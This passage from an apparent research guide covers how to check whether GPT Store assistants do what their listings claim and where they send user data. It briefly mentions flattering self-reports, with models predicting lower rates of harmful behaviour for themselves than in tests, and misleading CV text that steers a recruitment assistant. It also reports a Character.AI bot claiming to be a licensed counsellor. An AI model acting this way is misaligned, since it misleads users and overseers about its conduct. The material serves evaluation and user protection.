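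Brevity is a harder problem. On the researchers' scale, a description could get full marks even if the instructions went beyond it, so a short summary shouldn't have lost points for its length. Yet the reasons given for the scores include missing information and "specific vs. general", which suggests that the model sometimes marked descriptions down for leaving things out. A description that fits the 100-character limit in GPT Builder's old prompt has to leave things out when the instructions run to several pages.

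Fictional content may also have inflated the rate of inconsistencies. The later chart has nearly 3,000 instances of a mismatch between a fictional and a real task, making it the second most common type after mismatched details. For example, an assistant that plays a pirate might have a description written in the pirate's voice and instructions that plainly list rules for staying in character. A scorer could call those different tasks, even though a user who wanted to talk to a pirate would be able to.

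All of this would matter less if people had read a sample of the pairs and agreed with the scores. The 2024 version mentions manual verification in general terms, and its software marked scores of zero for manual review, but the paper reports no human check on the accuracy of the consistency scores. The later version says that the researchers sampled the results and found a false positive rate of about 7%. It doesn't give the sample size or say how many mismatches the model missed. The researchers also used the samples to adjust the prompt, so it isn't clear whether they measured the 7% on pairs they hadn't used for those adjustments.

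### Correcting for a scorer's mistakes

Two numbers describe how reliable a scorer is. Sensitivity is the share of real mismatches that it flags, and specificity is the share of matching pairs that it correctly leaves alone. A scorer's flags include the real mismatches it catches and the matching pairs it flags by mistake, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

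Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since then to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The table applies it to the 35.31% from 2024, using illustrative accuracies because nobody has published the real ones for Llama3-8B on this task.

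| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the scorer flags 35.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 32% |
| 80% | 70% | About 11% |
| 70% | 90% | About 42% |
| 66% | 73% | About 22% |

In the second row, 106 of every 1,000 assistants have a real mismatch. The scorer flags 80% of those, or about 85, and wrongly flags 30% of the other 894, or about 268. That makes 353 flags, which is very close to the observed rate, and three quarters of them are wrong. When most pairs match, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones. A scorer that often misses mismatches has the opposite effect, as the third row shows, so the true rate could also be higher than the published one.

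The accuracies in the last row come from a real test. Meng and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a far newer model than Llama3-8B, to report inconsistencies in 500 skills that human reviewers had already judged. Its published precision and recall imply a sensitivity of about 66% and a specificity of about 73%. These numbers don't transfer to the 2024 study, because a skill package can contain code and several documents and is harder to judge than a pair of short texts. They do show that 80% and 70% aren't absurdly pessimistic for a model working alone.

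The 7% in the later version points towards a higher rate. If it means that the scorer wrongly flagged 7% of matching pairs, specificity was 93%. The later version's observed rate of 34.6% then implies a true rate of about 30% if the scorer missed no mismatches, and about 38% if it missed one in five. If it means instead that 7% of the flags were wrong, the correctly flagged mismatches make up about 32% of all pairs, and any that the scorer missed would raise the true rate further. Both readings rule out the 11% scenario, but that conclusion depends on a single rounded figure from a sample of unknown size.

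The formula gives unreliable results when the scorer is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have labelled, and any error in those estimates carries through to the corrected rate. With sensitivity at 80%, moving specificity from 70% to 72% raises the corrected rate from 11% to 14%, and moving it to 68% lowers the rate to 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this happens because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the smaller that number is, the more the formula magnifies any error in the estimates.

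The same work warns against using one set of judge accuracies to correct results for different models when the judge is more reliable on some than on others. Pooling the stores could cause a similar problem. If Llama3-8B made more false alarms on role-play assistants than on office tools, a single correction would be wrong for both and would distort the comparison between FlowGPT and the GPT Store.

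### Has anyone repeated it?

No later study appears to have measured the mismatch in the GPT Store again. The later version of *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* reports a mismatch rate of 34.6% across 44,549 assistants, but it extends the earlier data rather than repeating the measurement. It adds 1,657 assistants from Character.AI, a platform for role-play characters, with a rate of 16.17%. The rates for the other three stores are unchanged to two decimal places. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed a comparison with the GPT Store as future work.

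The closest work since then is on skills, where researchers have done this check. Meng and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public registry, in June 2026. Two experienced reviewers judged each skill independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one inconsistency in 259 skills (52%). However, they looked for any conflict between what a skill declared and what it did, down to details such as the default format of an exported file. A skill can fail on such a detail without misleading anyone about its purpose.

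Other counts are higher because they compare different things. Wu and colleagues reported at least one discrepancy in 80.0% of skills, or 91.0% by a more inclusive count, but they used software to check each skill against 29 technical capabilities. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) looked at 770 skill listings that declare their capabilities and found that only 22% declared them accurately. Of the 770 listings, 59% left out a capability that the skill had, 39% declared one that it didn't have, and some did both.

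The number of omissions a study finds depends on what it counts as part of the description. Omissions were the most common fault in *Beyond Maliciousness*, but they made up only 41 of the 442 inconsistencies that Meng and colleagues found in their full set of 633 skills. This is probably because Meng's reviewers counted statements anywhere in a package as declarations, so a fact missing from the summary could still appear in the documentation. Someone browsing the GPT Store has no documentation to consult. A study that held the one-line description to the same standard would find omissions nearly everywhere, so a useful count has to include only those that would change a user's choice.

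Most custom GPTs are scheduled to stop running on 11 December 2026. After that, researchers won't be able to collect a new sample from the store, but they could still use old ones. Hou and colleagues have published their research materials. If these include the paired descriptions and instructions, or if the team shares them, a few people could label 400 pairs chosen at random from the 12,234. That would give the rate of real mismatches in the GPT Store sample to within about five percentage points, without having to correct for a scoring model. The labellers could also record which of the six kinds each mismatch was and whether it would have mattered to a user, information that a score of 0.25 doesn't provide.

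## Testing whether the assistant does what its listing says

A custom GPT's description can match its instructions exactly and still misdescribe what the assistant does, because the model sometimes doesn't follow those instructions. *Utilizing AI-Powered Thematic Analysis* describes a custom GPT that researchers had instructed to explain its decisions as it worked through a text. It rarely gave its reasons until they asked again in the chat.

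If the store description had promised explained decisions, that would have been a description-behaviour mismatch, a material difference between the description and what the assistant does when used. A mismatch can also occur when an assistant with a handbook attached answers from what the model learned in training instead of consulting it. The assistant may also do far more than the description suggests, which matters if someone chose it for its limits. Store users can't normally read the assistant's instructions, but they can all send it a message and read the reply.

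### Turning a description into prompts

The listing for the invented housing assistant from the previous section reads "Expert, up-to-date help for tenants across the UK. Drafts letters and court forms." Before running any tests, a tester writes at least one prompt for each claim and the condition a reply must meet to pass.

| Claim | Prompt | A reply passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| "across the UK" | "I rent a flat in Glasgow. How much notice must my landlord give me?" | Applies Scottish law and matches the official guidance |
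| "up-to-date" | A question about a rule that changed this year | Gives the new rule |
| "drafts court forms" | "Draft my defence to this eviction claim", with the facts | Produces a usable draft containing those facts |
| "expert" | Questions that a housing adviser has already answered | Agrees with the adviser on every point that affects what the tenant should do |

No single prompt can test whether an assistant is an "expert", so the tester has to decide what the word would mean in practice. If a description mentions a file, the best prompt asks for something found only in that file. For a charity's handbook on tenancy law, that could be the charity's opening hours. The assistant could answer a question about tenancy law correctly without opening the handbook.

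Testers should decide what counts as a pass before the test, because a model's fluent answer is easy to excuse afterwards. That standard also has to fit the assistant's description. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, gave a diagnostic question to 1,500 medical GPTs, and five scored zero for accuracy because they declined to give medical advice. Declining is a failure if the assistant's description promises a diagnosis, but a pass if it promises "no tailored medical advice".

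The tester next tries prompts outside the stated purpose. Some should be just outside it, such as a homeowner's question about a mortgage, and one or two should be far outside it, such as a request for a poem. Before sending each prompt, the tester writes down whether the description implies that the assistant will refuse.

The tester runs each prompt several times, because the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time, and starts a new chat for each run, because earlier messages influence later answers. The tester also runs every prompt in ordinary ChatGPT as a control, on the same day, with the same model and tools where possible. Ideally someone else marks the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.

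### What 20 questions can show

Suppose the adviser supplies 20 questions. The tester asks each one in three fresh chats and counts it as passed only if all three answers pass. The housing assistant passes 18 questions and ordinary ChatGPT passes 17.

A one-question lead is not good evidence that the configuration adds anything. If two identical assistants each had an 87.5% chance of passing any question, one chosen in advance would beat the other by at least one question in about 40% of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 17 percentage points worse than ordinary ChatGPT to 27 points better. With 18 passes for the housing assistant, ordinary ChatGPT would have to pass 11 or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5% level). The tester would need nearly 700 questions to reliably detect a real gap of five points.

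The assistant may still be good enough for a tenant, since it passed 90% of the questions. But the tenant could probably have got the same help from ordinary ChatGPT, without relying on a stranger's hidden instructions.

If an assistant passes all 20 independent trials, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 14%. That is the failure rate f at which the chance of 20 passes in a row, (1 − f)²⁰, falls to 5%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

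These figures assume independent trials, and repeats of one question aren't independent evidence about other questions. If the tester asked four questions five times each, and the assistant always got a given question either right or wrong, the 20 chats would amount to four trials. Zero failures in four trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. The housing test therefore counts questions and uses the repeats only to decide whether the assistant passed each one. The full comparison takes 120 chats, which is reasonable for an employer choosing a tool for its staff but far too many for a tenant with one problem.

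### A spreadsheet assistant and its control

Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) ran a small version of this test on a store GPT in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*. They screened five popular assistants that claimed to build spreadsheets and chose the best, Excel AI, which had more than two million conversations. A spreadsheet passed if each input had its own cell, formulas did all the calculations and contained no fixed numbers, the labels were suitable and the results were accurate.

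Excel AI passed seven of eight prompts. It failed on a question about a man who buys apples every day for a month, which gave no prices or quantities. Excel AI invented plausible ones and calculated each day's cost correctly, but it entered the costs as plain numbers rather than formulas, so they wouldn't change if the user altered a price. Someone glancing at the file would probably have accepted it, but it failed the rule about formulas.

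Ordinary ChatGPT passed all eight, and Excel AI passed seven. That difference is no evidence that Excel AI was worse, just as 18 against 17 is no evidence that the housing assistant was better. Ordinary ChatGPT's spreadsheets also had much less detail, which the pass condition didn't count, so a user who wanted titles and a clear layout might reasonably have preferred Excel AI.

Further runs of the failed prompt produced different spreadsheets. On a longer task, working out the cost of a garden wall, the researchers asked for formulas and got a file with none. They then accepted the assistant's offer of a "dynamic" version and got a model they would have congratulated a student for. When they tried the task again without their usual instructions and accepted a similar offer, Excel had to repair the file before it would open, and some of the formulas were wrong or missing. A reviewer who tried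 the task only once could have judged Excel AI either good or bad, depending on the run.

Grossman and colleagues also ran into practical problems. At least two custom GPTs were called Excel AI. Pressing "New chat" in ChatGPT's side menu opened ordinary ChatGPT, so a tester could unknowingly compare ordinary ChatGPT with itself. Excel AI's output changed over the three months of the project, so a control run in a different month wouldn't have been a fair comparison.

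In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a specialised psychiatry system called MIND had a mean accuracy score of 3.97, against 2.97 for ChatGPT, and also scored higher for completeness and safety. But a domain-specific model may differ from ChatGPT by much more than a page of instructions, so this result doesn't show that a typical store GPT would do as well.

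### Assistants that do more than they advertise

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of assistants outside their stated purpose, in *Beyond Jailbreak*. Their premise is that a programmer builds each function of a conventional app, whereas the creator of a custom GPT starts with a model that can already do thousands of things and tries to restrict it to a few. The app's capability space is the set of tasks that the creator means to leave available.

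In simplified notation, T is the set of intended tasks and C is the creator's constraints. The definition then has two parts:

P(the model completes task t, given C) > 0 for every t in T

P(the model completes task t, given C) = 0 for every t outside T

This definition is much stricter about tasks outside the boundary than tasks inside it. An assistant meets the first condition even if it drafts a correct letter only once in a thousand attempts, but writing a single poem breaks the second. The definition helps locate the boundary, but users also need to know how often the assistant succeeds within it.

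Zhang and colleagues use "capability downgrade" to describe someone's input making an app fail at its intended task. In their example, an unqualified applicant adds misleading sentences to a CV, and a recruitment assistant recommends the applicant. A "capability upgrade" is when an app performs tasks meant for a different kind of app. In early 2025, for instance, users of the social network Rednote got its new translation feature to carry out unrelated tasks.

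To measure upgrades, the researchers took the 50 most popular apps from each of four platforms: the GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze and Baidu's AgentBuilder. One app was no longer available, which left 199. They sorted the apps into 20 categories and collected test prompts for each. Some prompts were the sample questions that apps offer to new users, and GPT-4o wrote others to fall outside a particular app's purpose. Every app also got ten general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. GPT-4o also judged whether each reply completed the task, and human volunteers agreed with it on 283 of 300 sampled judgments. Some of its errors came from counting a written description of an image as an image.

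An app counted as upgraded if it could perform tasks from at least 15 categories. By that standard, 144 of the 199 apps (72%) did far more than their type suggested.

| Platform | Apps tested | Upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 50 | 49 |
| Coze | 50 | 35 |
| Poe | 50 | 33 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 27 |

OpenAI's defaults partly explain the GPT Store's figure. New custom GPTs came with web search and image generation switched on, so an assistant for any purpose could check the weather or draw a picture unless its creator restricted it. The apps that stayed within their purpose often had a firmer constraint than an instruction. For example, an IQ test on Coze took users through ten fixed questions, and one app on Poe produced an image whatever the user typed.

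Written limits helped too, though unevenly. The researchers built pairs of apps on all four platforms, one with unrestricted instructions and one with explicit limits added. The limits cut the number of out-of-scope tasks by anything from 5.3% to 80%, depending on the platform and the model. On AgentBuilder, one app went from performing 15 of 21 kinds of out-of-scope task to performing three. The same limits worked much less well with Claude 3 Haiku on Poe. So a change of model can loosen an assistant's limits too. (The study also found that people could get most of the apps past their safety restrictions.)

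Most of these upgrades don't make a description false, since an assistant that will also write a poem can still offer "help for tenants". Whoever pays for the model also pays for the poem, which is largely why Zhang and colleagues treat upgrades as a security problem. For users, upgrades matter when the description states a limit, such as "answers only from our handbook" or "gives hints but never does your homework". A parent who chose a tutor because of the homework limit can test this by asking it to do the homework.

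The downgrade results come from six small open models, so they don't give a failure rate for store apps. The researchers wrote 2,790 pairs of prompts, each with a plain version and one containing misleading material. The misleading version caused errors in 24% of pairs for the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 36% for the worst, Mistral-7B. Larger models may do better, but the method is easy to reuse. A tester could give the housing assistant a landlord's letter that confidently misstates the law and see whether the assistant corrects or repeats the error.

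### Automating the test

Writing prompts by hand for every assistant in a store would take far too long, so Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *LAQUAL*, used a language model for most of the work. Their system, LaQual, reduces each app's description to a short label and discards apps with too little use or too few features. It then writes three measures of quality for the label and a question for each measure, and scores the app's answers from 1 to 5. Speed counts for 20% of the final score.

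The researchers tested LaQual on AppBuilder, a Baidu platform. A search for "lawyer" found 18 apps and a search for a travel planner found 32, and LaQual kept six from each. A panel of 28 people, several of them experts in the subject, then rated the same apps on the same measures. The rank correlation between LaQual's scores and the panel's average was 0.62 for law and 0.60 for travel, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

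That is moderate agreement, but each correlation uses 18 points (six apps on three measures), so the true figure for law could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. LaQual could help someone make a shortlist, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rely on it to judge which of two legal assistants is better.

LaQual also doesn't test whether an app does what its own description says. All 18 legal apps got the same label, "law consulting analysis", so an app described as drafting court forms would be scored on the same three measures as one described only as explaining contracts. LaQual compares apps with one another and doesn't run the unmodified model as a control, so an app could rank first without adding anything to the model. A version with one prompt per claim, each also run in the unmodified model, would be much closer to the housing test.

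### Assistants advertised as therapists and doctors

Therapy suits a behaviour test because named therapies have recognisable techniques. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), for example, teaches people to notice and question unhelpful patterns of thought. The peer-reviewed study *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (Sobowale and Humphrey, 2025) tested the four most-used therapy assistants in the GPT Store. Each researcher played two fictional clients with depression, one of them a new mother, so every assistant had four full conversations. The researchers scored the transcripts using mostly yes-or-no questions.

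Two of the four assistants had "CBT" in their names, but neither used CBT techniques in any of its four conversations. All four assistants were warm, asked relevant questions and gave personalised replies, so a user who didn't know what CBT involves would have had little reason to suspect that it was missing. The researchers worry that such users might conclude that CBT doesn't work for them.

None of the eight conversations included CBT, which is fairly strong evidence that the assistants' names are inaccurate in promising it. If the two assistants are pooled, the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations with CBT is about 31%. But the conversations took place over just two days in June 2024, on GPT-4o. The study also had no control, so it can't show whether the creators' instructions made the assistants better or worse at therapy than ordinary ChatGPT.

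The conversations also revealed problems that readers could not have found in the listings. Every assistant recommended contacting another person when a client mentioned suicidal thoughts, but none consistently recommended professional help when a client described being too depressed to get out of bed. One assistant showed "Sponsored" suggestions based on what the client had said, including a parenting website for the new mother.

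In medicine, Ogundoyin and colleagues tested far more GPTs, but much more narrowly. They asked each of their 1,500 GPTs the same clinical question five times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and related qualities, and human reviewers agreed with its scores in at least 90% of the cases they checked. The average score was 0.92, and about a quarter of the GPTs scored 0.8 or lower.

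Asking a question five times shows how consistently an assistant answers it, but gives little information about how it would answer other medical questions. The study compared the GPTs with ten open medical models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, but not with ordinary ChatGPT. A bad score could therefore be due to the underlying model rather than the creator's work.

The study found that among the 1,000 most-used medical GPTs, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03) or with user reviews. Patients can tell whether an assistant is pleasant and quick, but often not whether its diagnosis is right.

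### Asking the assistant about itself

Asking an assistant what it is for and what it can't do is quicker than testing it, but it may not answer. In *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to the ten most-used health GPTs they found in September 2024. Two refused to answer any of them, including who they were for. One of them, a "Therapist • Psychologist", had more than 200,000 conversations, over half the total for all 1,055 health GPTs in the study. It may well have been instructed to keep its configuration secret, which by itself isn't evidence of deceit.

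Some of the answers were more informative than the listing. An assistant called "Mental Health Therapist" had the description "Progress Note". When asked, it explained that it writes up session notes for clinicians. Someone looking for emotional support would have learned from one question that it wasn't meant for them. The answers about safety were less helpful. None of the eight assistants that replied could give specific research evidence that it was safe, and seven argued that they didn't need regulatory approval.

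Chu and colleagues could not compare the answers with the hidden instructions, and nobody appears to have done this for store GPTs on any scale. In principle, a custom GPT should be able to report its instructions, because they are in the model's context during the conversation. But those instructions can also direct it to keep them secret or to play a character. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* gives an example from Character.AI, where a bot claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. A small notice at the bottom told users to treat everything the bot said as fiction.

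Models can also make things up without being told to. Zhang and colleagues considered asking apps to list tasks inside and outside their scope, but decided not to rely on the answers because an app might invent some tasks or reveal only part of what it could do. They did use the apps' descriptions of themselves to help write some test prompts. When Grossman and colleagues asked Excel AI about itself more than once, the answers were broadly similar but not the same.

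A model's account of how it behaves is even less reliable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine sets of tests, on behaviours such as giving in to a user's pushback and lying under pressure, then asked the models to predict their own rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour, which is close to useless. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves.

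The errors also made the models look better than they were. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when challenged on any subject, but it sometimes did in the tests.

This limit may not be permanent. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models can come to describe their learned behaviour faithfully without any training in self-report, but much later than they learn the behaviour itself. A user cannot tell from a store assistant's answer whether its model has reached that point.

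Both studies concern what models learned in training, so they don't measure how well a custom GPT reports its own instructions. They do suggest that asking an assistant what its instructions say is more useful than asking how well it performs. It may accurately say which countries it covers if the instructions mention them, but if asked how often it gets court deadlines wrong, it will guess, and the guess will probably be too low.

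### A five-minute check

1. Open the assistant from its own page and check the creator's name, in case another assistant has the same title.
2. Find the claim in the description that made you choose it. Ask a question that tests that claim and whose answer you already know or can look up. Decide what would count as a wrong answer before you press Enter.
3. Ask the same question in a new chat with ordinary ChatGPT. If the answers are equally good, you have no reason yet to prefer the custom GPT.
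4. In another new chat with the custom GPT, change one detail so that the question falls just outside the description. Swap London for Glasgow, say, and see whether the assistant notices.
5. Ask what it doesn't cover and whether it recommends particular products or firms. Take any limit it admits as a reason for caution, but don't take a denial as reassurance.

People who rely on a custom GPT can save their questions and its answers before it stops running. If a plugin replaces it, they can ask the plugin the same questions and compare the answers.

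This check can quickly expose a bad assistant but can't show that one is safe. Even if an assistant answers five different questions without a failure, its failure rate could still be up to 45%. The check will also miss anything that doesn't appear in the reply, such as where an action sends the user's data, and it will probably miss a slight preference for one firm's products.

Testing the assistant with practice questions is too weak a check to rely on when a single wrong answer could do serious harm, or when the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Medical, legal and financial questions often meet both conditions. A tenant with a hearing next week should confirm the deadline with the court or a housing adviser, even if the assistant got every practice question right.

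## Finding out where a custom GPT sends the user's data

A transfer of data to an outside server is the hardest thing for a user to detect when a description leaves it out, because the reply may look the same with or without the transfer.

### One request, from message to server

OpenAI's *GPT Actions* explains actions with the example of a user who asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington DC. The custom GPT has an action for weather.gov, the US government's forecast service.

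1. The creator has already written a specification for the action, in a standard format called OpenAPI. It names the outside server, the requests that the server accepts and the fields in each request. ChatGPT gives it to the model along with the instructions.
2. The user asks the question, and the model decides whether the action is relevant. According to OpenAI's *Weather.gov example*, it relies mainly on a title and description inside the specification. These are separate from the name and description in the store, and store users don't see them.
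3. The model fills in the fields. The first request needs a latitude and longitude, so the model turns "Washington DC" into 38.9072 and −77.0369.
4. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the request.
5. The request goes to weather.gov, which returns a code for the local forecast office and a position on its map grid. The model puts these into a second request and gets the forecast.
6. The model writes a packing list.

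The user sees a question and a packing list. Weather.gov receives the coordinates but not the question, because the specification has no field for it.

Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, tested what happens with other fields. They reproduced three actions from real GPTs and connected them to their own servers, which printed the data they received. A weather action received the location exactly as the user typed it. If the user gave no location, the server received none, and the researchers saw no sign that ChatGPT had inferred one from the user's IP address.

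The second action had a field called "original_text", and its server received the user's whole message. The creator had instructed the model in the specification to mask names and other sensitive details, but the model sent them unmasked. The third action, from a CV builder, had fields for contact details, salary and past jobs, and the model filled in every field it could from the prompt.

In these tests, the server received any data that the creator had asked for and the user had typed. OpenAI tells users that creators can't view their conversations with a GPT. That may be true inside ChatGPT, but a creator who runs the server that receives a field like "original_text" gets a copy of every message that triggers the action.

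### What the user approves

The creator has a lot of control over the approval prompt. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a setting that marks a request as "consequential". If the creator turns it on, ChatGPT must ask the user every time. If the creator turns it off, ChatGPT offers an "Always allow" button, which lets the user stop the prompts. If the creator leaves the setting out, ChatGPT offers the button for GET requests, which normally fetch information, and requires approval each time for all other types.

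OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. The setting is based on what a request does, which doesn't reliably indicate how much it reveals about the user. A medical search only fetches information, so by default the user can allow it permanently, even if the search text fully describes their symptoms.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT may send relevant parts of their input to outside services, and that it "does not audit or control" how those services use or store the data. It advises people to use only GPTs whose services they trust. Carrillo and colleagues object that users approve requests without clearly seeing what data they contain, and recommend letting users preview and edit the data before ChatGPT sends it.

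Deciding whom to trust is harder when a GPT has several actions. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, tried Healthy Chef, a recipe assistant with two actions. One sent the user's ingredients and dietary preferences to a recipe service. The other sent the user's entire message, including health details, to an advertising service. Someone who read "healthy recipes" in a description would expect the GPT to share data with a recipe service, but would have no reason to suspect that it also shared data with an advertising service.

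### Comparing three texts

Researchers can study what user data custom GPTs send without running thousands of them, because each action's specification lists the data fields it can send. They compare these fields with the privacy policy that the creator links to the action. The assistant's public description helps them judge whether its purpose requires the data.

Wu, Jaff and colleagues use five labels for the match between a field and a policy. The table illustrates each label with an invented housing action.

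| Label | Field in the specification | Privacy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Postcode | "We collect your postcode" |
| Vague | Postcode | "We collect information you provide" |
| Omitted | Email address | Mentions postcodes only |
| Ambiguous | Email address | "We collect no personal data", then "we use your personal data to improve our service" |
| Incorrect | Email address | "We do not collect personal information" |

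They count the first two as consistent and the other three as inconsistent. When sentences in a policy lead to different labels, the field gets the most favourable one.

Even when a policy passes this comparison, the user may not know what data is sent or who receives it. Suppose the housing action sends the tenant's full question to a law firm, and the firm's policy clearly covers it. If the description reads "Finds your nearest advice office", a tenant would expect to share only a postcode. The studies below measured how well specifications matched policies, but they didn't count how many store descriptions mentioned the transfer.

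### What the studies found

In May 2024, Wu, Jaff and colleagues collected 119,274 GPTs, mostly through outside directories, for a study first posted that August. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had actions. The researchers found 4,592 different actions and used GPT-4o to sort their fields into 145 types of data. Half of the actions collected at least five types, and a fifth collected ten or more. Most actions belonged to someone other than the GPT's creator. One advertising service, AdIntelli, was in 3.5% of the GPTs with actions, which could let it track a person across assistants.

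Among GPTs with actions, 9.1% asked for passwords, access keys or similar credentials, which OpenAI forbids. Most of these asked for an API key, a code that lets software use an online account, and only 0.7% asked for a password. In the study's best-known result, 5.8% of actions "clearly" disclosed their data collection. "Clearly" is a little too generous, because the 5.8% includes vague disclosures. But one undisclosed field was enough to keep an action out of the 5.8%, and nearly half of actions had consistent disclosures for more than half of the data they collected.

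Carrillo and colleagues started with 343,122 GPTs, collected partly in April 2024, and found 8,192 with actions. They could reliably extract the fields from 5,286 of these, which gave them 44,102 fields. They classified 35% of the fields as sensitive or identifying, a broad category that includes web addresses and the user's language. Without those two, the share falls to 23%. The largest group, at 11.5% of all fields, could capture whole messages or conversations.

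For 15% of the GPTs (792), the privacy policy covered all the personal data that the GPT sent. This share is higher than the 5.8% in the other study only because it includes 753 GPTs that sent no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. Of the nearly 4,000 GPTs that did send personal data, 39 had a complete policy. The standard was strict, however, and counted a vague statement or a parent company's general policy as only partial disclosure.

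Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, looked at what ordinary users can find out. They wrote software that opened the "Privacy settings" menu item on the pages of the 500 most popular GPTs. This item lists the domains a GPT's actions connect to and links to their policies. By the study's breakdown, 91 of the 500 GPTs (18%) used at least one outside service, and together they listed 109 domains. Actions were about four times as common as in the 2024 collection, so people who choose popular assistants may be more likely to encounter them. Links to 92 policies worked. Some of the others went to a company's homepage, and one was a placeholder address from a template.

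Hou and colleagues also examined 5,767 actions and judged that 1,688 of them (29.27%) over-collected sensitive data, meaning that the specification included types of data that the policy did not declare. Their list of the ten worst makes that figure look doubtful. The US National Park Service ranked first, supposedly for collecting passports, purchases, photos and audio, and PubMed, a public index of medical research, ranked second. A specification can describe what a service returns as well as what it receives, so the software probably mistook the Park Service's photos of parks for photos collected from users.

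Hou and colleagues also found 20 different privacy policies attached to an action called "Get weather data". The action was one of OpenAI's built-in examples, and Wu, Jaff and colleagues suspect that many creators added such examples by accident. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* requires a valid privacy policy link for any public GPT with actions, so each of these creators had to provide one.

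Many creators seem to have treated the privacy policy link as a formality. Wu, Jaff and colleagues found that 27% of the policies that recurred across different actions were empty. A third belonged to other services such as GitHub or Google, and some were only a tracking pixel, an invisible image that records visits. Carrillo and colleagues found 142 links to a Canadian government website, where users might learn about the law but not about the assistant.

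### How far to trust automated reading

These results depend on software because thousands of privacy policies are too many to read by hand. Wu, Jaff and colleagues used it to pick out the sentences about data collection and compare each field with those sentences. Two people checked its labels for 625 items. The labels were correct about 87% of the time. The software found 99% of the real inconsistencies, but 13% of the inconsistencies it reported were false alarms.

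These figures imply that about 150 of the 625 items had adequate disclosures, and that the software wrongly flagged nearly half of those 150. Both numbers are approximate because the published figures are averages. The errors compound in the 5.8% figure because an action had to pass on every item. If an action properly disclosed five items and the software's mistakes were independent, it would pass all five only about 4% of the time. The true share of actions with full disclosure could therefore be well above 5.8%.

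The broader finding is better supported, since the reviewers judged that about three quarters of the 625 items lacked an adequate disclosure. A third of the false alarms involved users' queries, where the software failed to connect a phrase like "all user input" with a search field. Another quarter occurred because it missed synonyms, such as "sex" for "gender".

Other work suggests that software can do better than this on narrower tasks. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) reports that the best models scored about 0.9 out of 1 on most fact-extraction tasks, and that larger models weren't always better. It also notes that human readers disagree with one another. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), people and a language model agreed on more than 80% of answers for three of four questions about shops' policies. Some of the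 disagreements arose because the people had missed a statement, once in a policy of 5,930 words and once in an introductory paragraph where they didn't expect it.

A model is a reasonable way to find the relevant sentence in a long policy, provided that someone then reads the sentence. The answer "The policy doesn't mention this" is especially worth double-checking, because that is where the software in the GPT study was most often wrong. Even a perfect reading can show only that two documents agree, not what the server keeps or whether a service such as Zapier, which connects thousands of other services, passes the data on.

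### What to check before allowing an action

A user can do most of this in a few minutes:

- Click the GPT's name and look for "Privacy settings". If the item is there, read the list of domains and ask what each one has to do with the description. A recipe assistant has an obvious use for a recipe service, but not for an advertising network.
- Open each policy. Check that it belongs to the service named, then search it for the kind of data you are about to type. Treat a missing or irrelevant policy as a reason not to send anything personal.
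- Choose to approve each request. A reply in *Automating api call confirmation in GPT* explains that the same menu lets users switch between this and "Always allow" for particular addresses. It is worth checking even on a familiar GPT, because OpenAI once recommended "Always allow" as a workaround during a fault.
- Leave out names, account numbers and anything else the task doesn't need, as if the whole message were going to the outside service. GPTs don't use saved memory or previous conversations, so a new chat limits what an action can send. Typing @ to bring a GPT into an existing chat does the opposite, since the GPT gets everything already in that chat.
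- Before a GPT stops running, write down its domains. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT may not delete what an outside service has stored, so anyone who wants that data erased will need to know whom to ask.

Workplace administrators have stronger controls. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that they can block GPTs made outside the organisation or allow only those approved by a workspace owner. They can also limit actions to a list of approved domains, but this list covers only GPTs created in the workspace, so it does not restrict public ones. Approving a domain also approves its subdomains, so a broad entry can allow more services than intended.

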